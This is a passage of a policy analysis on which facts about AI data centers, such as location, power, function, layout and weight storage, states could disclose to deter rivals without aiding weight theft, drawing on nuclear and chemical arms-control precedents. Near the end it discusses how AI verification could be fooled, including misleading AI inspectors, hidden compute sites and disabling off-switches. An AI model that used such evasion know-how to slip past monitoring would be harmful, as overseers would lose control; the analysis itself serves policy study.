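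Disclosure can also make an attack less likely. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognized that inspections would show that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which reduced the Soviet incentive to attack. Proof that a data center only serves customers likewise reduces a rival's incentive to attack, and a state may well offer that proof without any agreement.

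The result also depends on whose losses count. An owner will count the whole commercial value of stolen weights as a loss. Someone who cares about both countries might subtract much of the thief's gain from that loss, and would then worry mainly about whether the theft makes war or a loss of control over AI more likely. Governments will presumably start from their own losses, so a government may still require something in return for a disclosure that benefits the two countries overall, such as an equally valuable disclosure from its rival.

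### Location and layout in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Effective deterrence adds 100 points, a theft of the weights subtracts 40, and an unjustified attack subtracts 150 because it could start a war. The rival already knows where most of the sites are but not how they are arranged inside.

| | Location | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of effective deterrence | 2% | 1% |
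| Added chance of theft | 0.1% | 5% |
| Added chance of unjustified attack | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Expected gain from deterrence | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected loss from theft | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Expected loss from unjustified attack | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Net result | +1.21 | −1.30 |

The owner should disclose the location and keep the layout secret. The earlier sorting of attack methods suggests that the layout is more useful to a thief than the location, so disclosing it would add more to the risk of theft. Disclosing the layout would help deterrence only by making covert sabotage and cyberattacks more feasible.

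The result for location hardly depends on the loss from theft, which would have to exceed 1,250 points before secrecy became the better choice. It depends much more on the risk of attack, since secrecy would be better if disclosing the address raised the chance of an unjustified attack by more than about 1.3 percentage points. An owner deciding whether to declare a site's location should therefore worry more about an attack by a hostile or nervous rival than about theft by spies.

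Disclosing a site's layout would be worthwhile only if the loss from a theft were less than 14 points. This threshold depends on how good the rest of the security is. In the earlier example of remote and close-access theft, secrecy about a site's interior and staff reduced the chance of theft by 2 percentage points if the network was weak and by 9.5 if it was strong. With those figures in place of 5 percent, the threshold would be 35 points for a weak network and about 7 for a strong one.

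### Three positions on theft by a rival state

Hendrycks and colleagues think companies should defend against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who might leak a model out of conviction, but shouldn't try to keep out the most capable states, because security at that level is implausible. Stopping a superpower, they write, could take years of extreme effort. A company would have to remove researchers who are Chinese nationals, a double-digit percentage at most American AI companies, and this would drive that talent abroad. It would also have to move the remaining staff to an isolated place. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such measures to fail, harm the country's competitiveness and make escalation under MAIM more likely.

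This is mainly an argument about cost and feasibility. Hendrycks and colleagues call theft by a rival superpower "concerning", but they consider the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction potentially far worse, because nobody could reverse it and terrorists could use the model. In terms of the rule, they give more reason to think the added chance of theft is small than to think the loss would be small, since a floor plan doesn't help a superpower much if it can steal the weights anyway.

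Their example of an escalation ladder also lists the theft of weights as covert sabotage, next to spoiled training runs and chips that fail too often. Theft is an odd item on this list because it leaves the owner's project running. It makes sense if the aim is to stop one state from monopolizing the most advanced AI, since a rival can end a monopoly by getting a copy. On this view, the possibility of theft contributes to deterrence, because a state gains less by racing ahead if its rival can take the result.

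The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to keep out the most capable states. Its members could accept some of what Hendrycks and colleagues say about cost and still think the effort worthwhile, because they see a superpower stealing the weights as one of the main dangers. Their draft standard would also hinder covert sabotage and leave a rival more dependent on physical strikes, so an SL5 advocate who accepted MAIM would have a good reason to declare where the sites are.

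Barnett and Scher think mutual sabotage requires a level of security between these two positions, enough to stop terrorists but not states. They don't recommend mutual sabotage, and would prefer an international halt to dangerous AI development. They rate mutual sabotage as having a low risk of misuse, a medium risk of losing control of AI, and a high risk of war. They give an American national project to win the race the same ratings for misuse and war, but a higher one for losing control.

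Such an intermediate level can exist only while states are much better at hacking and spying than criminals and terrorists. AI could reduce this difference by giving small groups skills that now require a large agency. A company would then have to choose between stopping nearly everyone and letting in some very dangerous people.

### Whether a stolen copy makes the rivals safer

The case for tolerating theft is that a state has a motive to attack if it fears falling hopelessly behind, and a copy of the leading model can narrow the gap and reduce that fear. But the effect of a single theft is temporary. If the leader is a year ahead, the thief catches up on the day of the theft and begins to fall behind again when the leader finishes its next model. To stay level, the thief would have to steal every important model or have enough chips to build its own.

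If the stolen model can do AI research by itself, the thief gets a research workforce as well as a finished product. The size of that workforce depends on how many chips the thief has. With half as many chips as the developer, the thief could run about half as many copies, which might be enough to keep the gap between them from becoming decisive. But a second state could then start an intelligence recursion of its own.

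Hendrycks and colleagues compare a race in which several powers risk losing control of AI to global Russian roulette. If one project had a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control, two independent projects would have a 19 percent chance that at least one did. A stolen copy would share many of the original model's flaws, so the increase might be smaller. It could also be larger, because the thief wouldn't know the model's faults as well as its developers do and might be in more of a hurry.

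The prospect of theft could also change how fast the leader moves. If a rival will soon steal every new model, the leader gains less by racing and might slow down. It might instead hurry to use its advantage before losing it, or skip safety tests because it no longer has months to spare. There is little evidence about which effect would be stronger, but a government that believes its survival depends on staying ahead seems more likely to hurry.

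A stolen model can also spread further. Suppose that each state that holds the weights has a 5 percent chance per year of losing them to terrorists or criminals. A second holder would raise the chance of at least one such theft per year from 5 to 9.75 percent. The state that stole the weights would have its own reasons to guard them, since terrorists threaten it too, but the original owner couldn't inspect its security. This weakens the distinction that Hendrycks and colleagues draw between theft by a superpower and release to the public, because the superpower might leak the model. It is also a problem for Barnett and Scher's intermediate level of security, since the non-state actors it keeps out could try to steal the weights from the thief instead.

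Theft by a rival is therefore probably a moderate loss while models can't advance AI research on their own, and the narrower gap between the two sides may offset part of that loss. Once a model can do such research, the dangers of a second recursion and of further leaks look greater than the benefit of a smaller gap. The strongest counterargument is that a rival that can't copy the model may bomb the site, which would be worse than most thefts.

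### How the loss from theft changes the decision

The next table repeats the example with three values for the loss from theft and changes nothing else. A loss of 10 points might suit someone who thinks a rival's copy mostly narrows the gap, and a loss of 100 points might suit someone who thinks theft is as bad as the loss of effective deterrence. None of the writers has given a figure for the loss from theft.

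| Loss from theft | Net result for location | Net result for layout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +1.24 | +0.20 |
| 40 points | +1.21 | −1.30 |
| 100 points | +1.15 | −4.30 |

People who disagree about theft could therefore still agree to declare locations, as long as they thought an unjustified attack unlikely. They would disagree about layout, where disclosure is better than concealment only at the lowest of the three values, and only slightly.

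Judging each fact separately can understate the danger of disclosing several. A floor plan or an address alone is of limited use to an intruder. An owner who has already declared the address should judge the layout, the guards' shifts or the name of the cooling contractor by what each would reveal when combined with the facts already declared.

Disclosure is also hard to reverse. A data center may stand for many years, while the models in it become more capable every few months. If an owner disclosed the layout when a theft would have meant a loss of 10 points, the rival would still have the plans when the loss had grown to 100. The owner could change the locks, the networks and the guards' routines, but moving the walls would be much harder. The rule should therefore use the largest loss that seems likely while the building is in use. For layout, this makes secrecy the safer choice even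 for someone who isn't very worried about theft today.

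## What rival states have told each other about sensitive sites

Several hostile governments have told each other where their nuclear sites are, and India and Pakistan still do so every year. They have revealed much less about what is inside. In Iraq and Iran, by contrast, international inspectors went into the sites, and air strikes followed. These two cases are the best examples for people who favor secrecy.

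### Missile bases under New START

New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, carrying a total of up to 1,550 warheads. The two governments agreed to keep land-based launchers only at missile bases and bombers only at air bases. They also recorded details of their forces in a shared database and notified each other of any changes.

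The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out how precise the site information had to be. For a base with missile silos, the owner supplied a scale map showing the location of every silo. The map of an air base showed runways, parking areas, shelters and hangars. Each map gave coordinates and the facility's function. If a relevant structure was underground, the owner drew its outline and marked the vehicle entrances.

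The required items cover nothing inside the outer walls, so they leave out floor plans, guards' routines and staff names. Inspectors could visit up to 18 times a year and saw somewhat more, but under the host's control. Escorts decided how inspectors moved around the country and where they stood to read a missile's identification number. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover the warheads to hide their shape.

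The maps also left out most mobile forces. A submarine base's map covered the piers and the water within five kilometers of them, but neither side had to reveal where its submarines patrolled. Russia and the United States therefore shared mainly the positions of weapons that satellites could find anyway.

The two governments gave each other coordinates, site maps and identification numbers, but neither could publish them unless both agreed. Either could publish the total numbers of weapons. This kept the maps from terrorists and third countries. A similar rule would do little to protect the large American data centers whose addresses anyone can look up, but it might make China more willing to declare sites that are not in public sources.

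New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). *New START* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists its expiration date as February 5, 2026. The exchanges had broken down earlier. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases after helping Ukraine attack them with drones. The United States later stopped sending Russia updates on the location of its missiles and launchers. Both countries still have the old maps, and because silos don't move, neither can undo its disclosure of where they are.

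There is no convincing public case of either side misusing the data. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers parked in the open. New START, which some commentators blamed for keeping the planes visible, would have let Russia put them under a roof, because its ban on concealment exempts shelters that protect weapons from the weather. Ukraine also did not need the treaty's maps to find the air bases, which were decades old and easy to see in commercial satellite images.

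### The yearly lists of India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, which had fought three wars, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January 1, each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its facilities. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and facilities since January 1, 1992, under an agreement that entered into force in January 1991 (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). They did so for the 35th consecutive year on January 1, 2026, simultaneously in both capitals (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). The two countries had clashed less than eight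 months earlier, in May 2025 (Husain, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*, 2026).

This is the clearest case of rivals sharing the locations of sites but not their layouts. Neither country has to describe a facility's interior, admit inspectors or publish the list, and neither can check whether the other's list is complete. After the first exchange, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant, but the exchanges continued.

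The agreement may have survived such doubts because an omission mostly hurts the country that makes it. A government that leaves a plant off its list has little basis for complaint if the other side bombs it by mistake. A vulnerability agreement would reverse this incentive, because a state would gain from leaving out its most important data center. The lists are therefore a better model for declaring sites that a rival should spare, such as data centers that only serve customers, than sites it should be able to strike.

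There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has used the lists of nuclear sites they exchange to choose targets. During the fighting in May 2025, rumors spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, a site often associated with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal publicly denied it, which suggests that, at a minimum, India did not want others to think it attacked such sites.

### Permitted areas under the ABM Treaty

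The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited where the United States and the Soviet Union could place missile defenses, but it did not require either side to supply a map of them. Each country could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 they reduced this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota.

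Each area had a radius of 150 kilometers, so it was about the size of the Republic of Ireland. The treaty therefore revealed a defense's position only roughly, but precisely enough for its purpose, because any interceptor base outside the circle would be a violation. The two countries relied on their own satellites to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. They did not agree to any inspections.

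The Soviet negotiators were reluctant to volunteer even facts the Americans already knew. To avoid misunderstandings about where each side could test its defenses, the American delegation named two American test ranges and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation named no ranges in its answer and said each side could identify the ranges by its own means.

A site's function caused more trouble than its location. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new radars that warn of a missile attack only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide defense. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

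The ABM Treaty kept both sides vulnerable by restricting their defenses, without requiring either to share information that a thief or an attacker could use. A ban on missile defenses around AI data centers could work similarly, but a rival would not learn from it which data center mattered. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build wider missile defenses.

### Chemical plants and trade secrets

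The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers private companies with secrets to protect. Many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons, so member states must declare civilian plants that make or use certain amounts of them. They send these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which gives other members the data they need to be sure of compliance.

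A declaration gives the company's name and the site's exact address. For plants that handle the more dangerous of these chemicals, it also identifies the building. Other details can be less precise. For example, a company that makes a common industrial chemical may have to declare only that it produced between 30 and 200 tonnes that year, which gives outsiders just a rough idea of how well the business is doing.

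The convention also lets a host protect secrets during inspections. Under its managed access rules, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists, so the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It can also let them choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching all of them. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

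These rules apply most fully to challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice search of a site in another member's territory. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the most confrontational use of managed access remains untested. The OPCW has, however, carried out thousands of routine inspections at industrial sites, where hosts may also protect confidential information as long as they demonstrate compliance.

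Other rules guard against inspectors disclosing what they remember. A country can reject individual inspectors in advance, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Some governments wanted more protection. American law, for instance, forbids sending samples from inspections in the United States to laboratories abroad.

There is no well-known case of an OPCW inspector stealing a company's trade secrets. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a company may not notice such a theft or may choose not to disclose it. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters to break into its wireless network. They were probably more interested in the organization's investigations of poisonings than in factories. But an inspectorate that kept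 the floor plans of AI data centers would be an obvious target for the same kind of operation.

### UN inspectors and the 1998 air strikes on Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles and to give inspectors unrestricted access. Having lost the war, Iraq had little choice. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could demand entry to any site, including offices of the security services.

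In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not fully cooperating. The United States and Britain responded with four days of air strikes, Operation Desert Fox. According to the Arms Control Association, they used about 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties against more than 100 targets and damaged 85 percent of them.

Three weeks later, the Boston Globe and the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the inspections as a cover. Relying on these reports, McLaughlin (1999) wrote in *UN inspectors in Iraq helped spy for the CIA* that the spying included efforts to track Saddam Hussein and other senior officials, and that the United States later used information from the inspectors to target strikes meant to kill him. He was writing for the World Socialist Web Site, which strongly opposed the strikes. EBSCO's *Iraq Disarmament Crisis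 Climaxes in Air Strikes* describes the infiltration of the inspection teams as an allegation.

The choice of targets is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove it. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *Operation Desert Fox* lists seven categories of targets, including the production of weapons of mass destruction and the security forces connected with them. UNSCOM's inspectors knew a great deal about both, but American planners would have wanted to hit them anyway and had other sources.

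If the reports are right, the most damaging information concerned people and their routines. Factories stay where they are, and many were already known. The Iraqi security services that hid weapons documents from the inspectors also protected Saddam, so inspectors learned how his guards worked by investigating how the documents were hidden. Similarly, the staff who control access to the model weights in an AI data center might be the people inspectors most need to question and spies most want to identify.

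The strikes also ended UN inspections for almost four years, until Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections never reassured the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programs, and that this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

### Iran, the IAEA and the attacks of June 2025

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Iran to declare its nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and open them to inspectors. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed several of them. By July Iran was accusing the agency of passing on confidential information that helped Israel, as Fair Observer reported in *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025).

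Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, made the accusation more specific in November 2025. He said the first site struck was a plant making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and that only the IAEA had information about its location (Iran International, *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*, 2025). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the accusations against his agency "lies" and said the attacked sites, and much of what happened in them, were publicly well known (The Jerusalem Post, 2025).

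Grossi is clearly right about the main sites. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders announced the one at Fordow in 2009. Israel also had its own sources. In 2018 its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive and gave the IAEA much of the material, so at least some information went from Israel to the agency, the reverse of what Iran alleges. Eslami's claim about the fuel plant is harder to judge from outside, but he offered no public proof that the agency had leaked the plant's location.

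Iran has also complained about the IAEA's public statements. Its foreign ministry spokesman claimed that Grossi's statements had paved the way for the attacks, according to Iran International. After the war, Iran protested that Grossi had discussed the location of its uranium stocks and the coordinates of its facilities with the media, as IMNA reported in *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. New START's ban on publishing coordinates was meant to prevent such disclosures.

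Inspectors lost most of their access in stages. After the attacks, Iran passed a law restricting its cooperation with the IAEA, but on September 9, 2025, the two agreed on how to resume inspections. By November 19, the agency had inspected many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). Its board then passed a resolution demanding full access and precise information, and Iran declared the September agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

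The 2026 war further hindered inspections in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the IAEA had still not visited the sites bombed in 2025 and that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

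Iran's objection to inspections is now about future attacks as much as past ones. In a note published in IRIB News' *ایران* (2026), its mission in Vienna objected that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would inevitably learn what inspectors found. The mission saw no firm guarantee that the information would not be used in further attacks. The concern is reasonable, although it also suits a government that may want to hide what it has left. The United States and its European allies answer that no technical obstacle prevents inspections and accuse Iran of stonewalling.

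The attackers also lost information. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. Since then, it hasn't been able to verify where the uranium is, how much remains or what form it is in. The agency calls this "a matter of serious proliferation concern" in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Inspectors were due to visit the plant on June 13, the day the bombing began.

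A strike on an AI data center could leave a rival in a similar position, and surviving copies of the model weights would be even harder to account for than uranium.

### Where rivals shared location without layout

The table compares what each side had to reveal in these cases and what is publicly known about misuse.

| Case | Recipient | Location | Layout | Reported misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
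| New START | The rival | Coordinates and scale maps | Outlines of structures, no floor plans | No convincing case |
| India-Pakistan agreement | The rival | Latitude and longitude | Nothing | None known |
| ABM Treaty | The rival | Permitted areas of 150 km radius | Nothing | None known |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectorate, with some data for other members | Address, sometimes the building | Inspections under managed access | No well-known theft by inspectors |
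| Iraq, 1991–1998 | UN inspectors | Any site on demand | Intrusive searches | Alleged use in targeting air strikes |
| Iran | IAEA | Declared facilities | Design information and inspections | Alleged by Iran, denied by the IAEA |

India and Pakistan told each other where their sites were but not how they were laid out. New START disclosed only a little more, since its maps showed structures only from the outside. Both arrangements lasted through years of hostility. The serious allegations of misuse come from Iraq and Iran, where inspectors went inside. At first sight, this supports disclosing the locations of AI sites and keeping their interiors secret.

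But six cases are few, and they differ in more than the information disclosed. Iraq and Iran faced much stronger opponents that had already threatened them with force, and neither could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia could retaliate that way, and so could India and Pakistan from 1998 at the latest. Fear of retaliation may explain better than the limits on disclosure why nobody bombed the sites these four countries declared. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so in this respect they resemble the parties to the treaties more than Iraq or Iran.

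New START is a good precedent for the danger of a strike but a poor one for the danger of theft. A missile silo holds nothing that a visitor could copy and carry away. If Russia learns where an American silo is, it can aim at it, but it can't use the location to obtain the missile. The owner can also launch the missile before an attack arrives, but has no equivalent option for a data center. Disclosing a data center's address may therefore help an attacker more than disclosing a silo's did, unless the owner has other sites that can continue the work.

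A chemical plant is closer to a data center because its owner worries about theft. The convention's record suggests that private companies can tolerate inspections if they can cover equipment and limit sampling. But a competitor who glimpses part of a chemical process still has to build a plant and make the process work, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. The same small lapse by an inspector could therefore harm an AI company far more than a chemical company.

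These precedents support declaring the location of AI sites to a rival that can retaliate, especially where satellites have already found the sites. They give much weaker support for letting that rival inside, even under managed access, because none of them required a state to show its rival the inside of a building that held something so valuable and so easy to copy.

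## How an agreement could disclose enough to strike but little to steal

A vulnerability agreement modeled on the lists that India and Pakistan exchange each year would disclose only the sites' addresses. Thieves would learn nothing from it about the interior of each site, but a rival would not learn which site to strike. The owner would have to disclose more, preferably facts that help a striker much more than a thief.

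### A schedule of disclosure

The table divides site information into eight items. The entries apply to a site whose network is isolated, so a thief has to get someone into the building. The last column applies the rule that an owner should disclose a fact only if the gain in deterrence outweighs the added risks of theft and unjustified attack.

| Item | Does a striker need it? | Does a thief profit? | Already known? | Declare it? |
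|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | A little | Mostly for large American sites, less for Chinese ones | Yes |
| Power capacity | Roughly, to pick out the major sites | Hardly | Approximately, for many large sites | Yes, as a range |
| Function | Yes, especially with few weapons | Yes, it shows where to place an agent | Only roughly | Yes, with limits |
| External utilities | For attacks on power or cooling | A little, through contractors | Largely, from images and permits | No need |
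| Interior layout | Only for sabotage from inside or by hacking | Yes, a lot | Hardly, apart from some blueprints | No |
| Weight storage | To stop the owner from resuming work | Yes, more than from any other item | No | No |
| Security arrangements | Only for sabotage from inside or by hacking | Yes, a lot | Hardly | No |
| Staffing | Only for recruiting insiders | Yes | Partly, mostly contractors | No |

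To leave a project strikable, its owner would have to disclose at least the location of every large site, its approximate power capacity and some indication of its function. Capacity shows which sites are big enough for a leading project and lets a rival compare the list with its own estimate of the owner's chip count. A range such as 100 to 300 megawatts is precise enough for both purposes. The owner would have to promise not to hide external utilities, but it wouldn't need to declare them, because satellites can photograph the substation and most cooling equipment.

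Leaving out the other four items weakens deterrence, because hackers and recruited insiders would need them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks on AI projects so that they can avoid physical attacks, but a minimal declaration mainly helps with physical attacks. The rival would have to get the other four items by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy at present, and write that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Spying would be much harder if companies reached SL5.

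The parties also have to decide which sites are large enough to declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under an international agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and three set a level of computing power above which a cluster needs monitoring or a license. In a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), monitoring begins at 16 H100 chips. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 100 H100s in Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and roughly 1,000 in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

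These proposals aim to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, whereas a vulnerability agreement only has to cover sites that could host a leading project. A threshold of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, would probably be low enough to include those sites, and it would keep the list manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above that size worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

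### One label for several sites

A site's function is the hardest item in the set to disclose safely. As a compromise, the owner could name a group of sites and declare that the decisive project runs at one of them. The group can be as large as the number of sites the rival can strike. In the example with eight sites and three strikes, the owner would name three. The next table shows how the size of the group affects a rival with three weapons and a thief with one agent, who picks a site from the group at random.

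| Sites in the group | Strike succeeds if every weapon works | Strike succeeds if each weapon has a 50% chance | Thief picks the right site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 (no label) | 38% | 19% | 13% |

If the rival has reliable weapons, disclosing a group of three sites that includes the right one does not reduce its ability to destroy that site, and it cuts the thief's chance to a third. If the weapons are unreliable, that ability falls considerably, because the rival has to spread its strikes instead of aiming them all at one building. Striking all three sites would also destroy two harmless data centers. A patient thief could place an agent at each site, so the compromise works best where strict vetting makes agents scarcer than missiles.

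The two sides would also have to agree on what the label means. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from research the models do inside the company. Their main use case for SL5 is a laboratory that has almost fully automated its AI research. A site where such models run experiments might not train frontier models or serve customers, but it could still be carrying out the intelligence recursion that MAIM is meant to deter. An agreement that distinguished only between training models and serving customers would not cover such a site.

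### The place where the owner keeps the weights

Whether to declare where the weights are is an easier decision, because a rival doesn't need to know this to strike. If it knows where all the large clusters are, it can try to destroy the chips that run the model and ignore the copies of the weights. An agreement could therefore cover chips as completely as possible and leave out weights.

The rival could then count only on causing a delay. Declaring the backup copies would hardly change this, because an owner can make another copy of a file much faster than anyone can update a list, and the rival could never be sure the list was complete.

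The function label still partly reveals where the weights are, because a running project needs them on site. Naming a group of sites rather than a single site reveals less. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a company could also announce that it has built hidden weaknesses into its weights, whether or not it has. A thief who used the weights might then expose his own systems. This could deter a thief who already knew the address, although a capable state would presumably test a stolen model before relying on it.

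### Confidential lists and coarse data

Governments can exchange lists of their AI sites and promise not to publish them. This is the most mature way of limiting harm from disclosure, because it needs no new technology and rivals have done it with nuclear sites for decades. It keeps the facts from terrorists and third countries, but not from the rival's own spies, whom the owner fears most as thieves. It therefore suits only facts that the rival can learn without serious harm to the owner.

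Coarse data can protect against the rival as well. Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that monitoring is safer when the parties can fix its level of detail and timing, and can prove that nobody exceeds those limits. Electricity data can be coarser than location data, since an area as large as those in the ABM Treaty would be useless for aiming at a building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists power draw among the possible clues to a site's function. Frequent readings could also reveal when a training run started or failed, whereas a monthly total would show only how busy the site was.

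Delaying a disclosure is less useful than making it less precise, because a delay can't favor a striker over a thief, or the reverse. Suppose the owner reports each site's function three months late. Both learn where the project is if it hasn't moved, and both get an outdated answer if it has.

### An inspectorate and managed access

An inspectorate could receive a full declaration from one state and pass only part of it to the rival. That part would have to include locations, because the rival can't strike a site whose address it doesn't know, and it would hardly trust an international body to hand over the address in a crisis. But the inspectorate could examine the evidence for a site's function and tell the rival only that the declared function was correct.

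An international inspectorate would leak mostly through its staff. Vaynman notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted. The inspectorate's files would also hold details of many sites, so a single theft could expose them all. International inspectorates have existed for decades, but none has the right to enter AI data centers.

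Inside a data hall, managed access would let inspectors count racks and compare the count with the declared power capacity while the host covered screens and labels. Under the design proposed by Thiergart and colleagues, the host could admit inspectors to "Black Zones", which have no network path to protected information, and keep them out of the Red Zones. Inspectors could then examine much of the cooling and power equipment without coming near the weights. They would learn something about the guards and the layout, but nothing about what the chips were doing.

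Instruments could fill part of this gap. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tamper-proof cameras, and data centers already have security cameras. A camera at the door of a hall could show whether anyone brought chips in or took them out. A meter on the network cables could measure how much data the chips exchange without reading it. This would give a clue to what the chips are used for, because large training runs usually need a lot of communication between chips. Inspectors could also choose a piece of declared work at random and have a trusted machine repeat it. But the owner would have to give that machine the model and the data, which would create another place to steal them from.

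*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification soon. Security features built into the chips are less ready. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial AI chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks, and under a treaty, the party with the strongest reason to tamper with the chips would have physical access to them.

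### AI inspectors that return only a verdict

The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would report only whether a site was creating a destabilizing model. That yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, too little to convey a floor plan, but twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. An agreement would therefore have to fix in advance the questions and how often anyone may ask them. Even a single "yes" would reveal that the site runs a decisive project.

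Nuclear researchers have worked on a simpler version of this problem. Vaynman describes information barriers, which remove sensitive details from a measurement of a warhead, and zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. These methods work well when there is a known object for comparison. But there is no standard example of a dangerous AI project, so inspectors of AI sites would have to use judgment.

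The inspector would also read material written by the inspected party, which might be intended to mislead it. Thiergart and colleagues call reliably detecting such material an open research problem and consider today's best defenses insufficient against sophisticated attackers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes AI-enabled verification as under-explored and dependent on favorable progress in capability and safety. An agreement signed in the next few years shouldn't rely on AI-enabled verification.

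### What chip geolocation can confirm

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that report where they are. A chip exchanges signals with several computers at known positions, and the delays limit how far it can be from each one. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer as long as the key that signs its answers stays inside the chip.

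The method is reportedly accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country but not to identify a site. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometers covers about 31,000 square kilometers, enough for more than a thousand campuses as big as the one originally planned in Abu Dhabi.

Geolocation could still help check a declaration. If far more chips reported from a country than its declared sites could power, some would have to be at undeclared sites, and knowing the total would hardly help a thief. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed the method to stop smuggling, and China is unlikely to install American tracking software in chips it makes itself. China might also reasonably suspect that the software could turn the chips off, since the proposal includes chips that deactivate themselves in unauthorized areas.

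Joint off-switches are another suggested way to stabilize MAIM. A rival that shared control of such a switch could stop a project without knowing its address, which would avoid much of the conflict over disclosure. But each side would have to trust that the other couldn't trigger the switch alone or disconnect it from its own chips.

### Undeclared sites and decoys

A state could leave its most important site off the list. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but they can't rule out that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected if a state tried to hide them. They caution that the lower limit for detection rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence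 agencies may do better.

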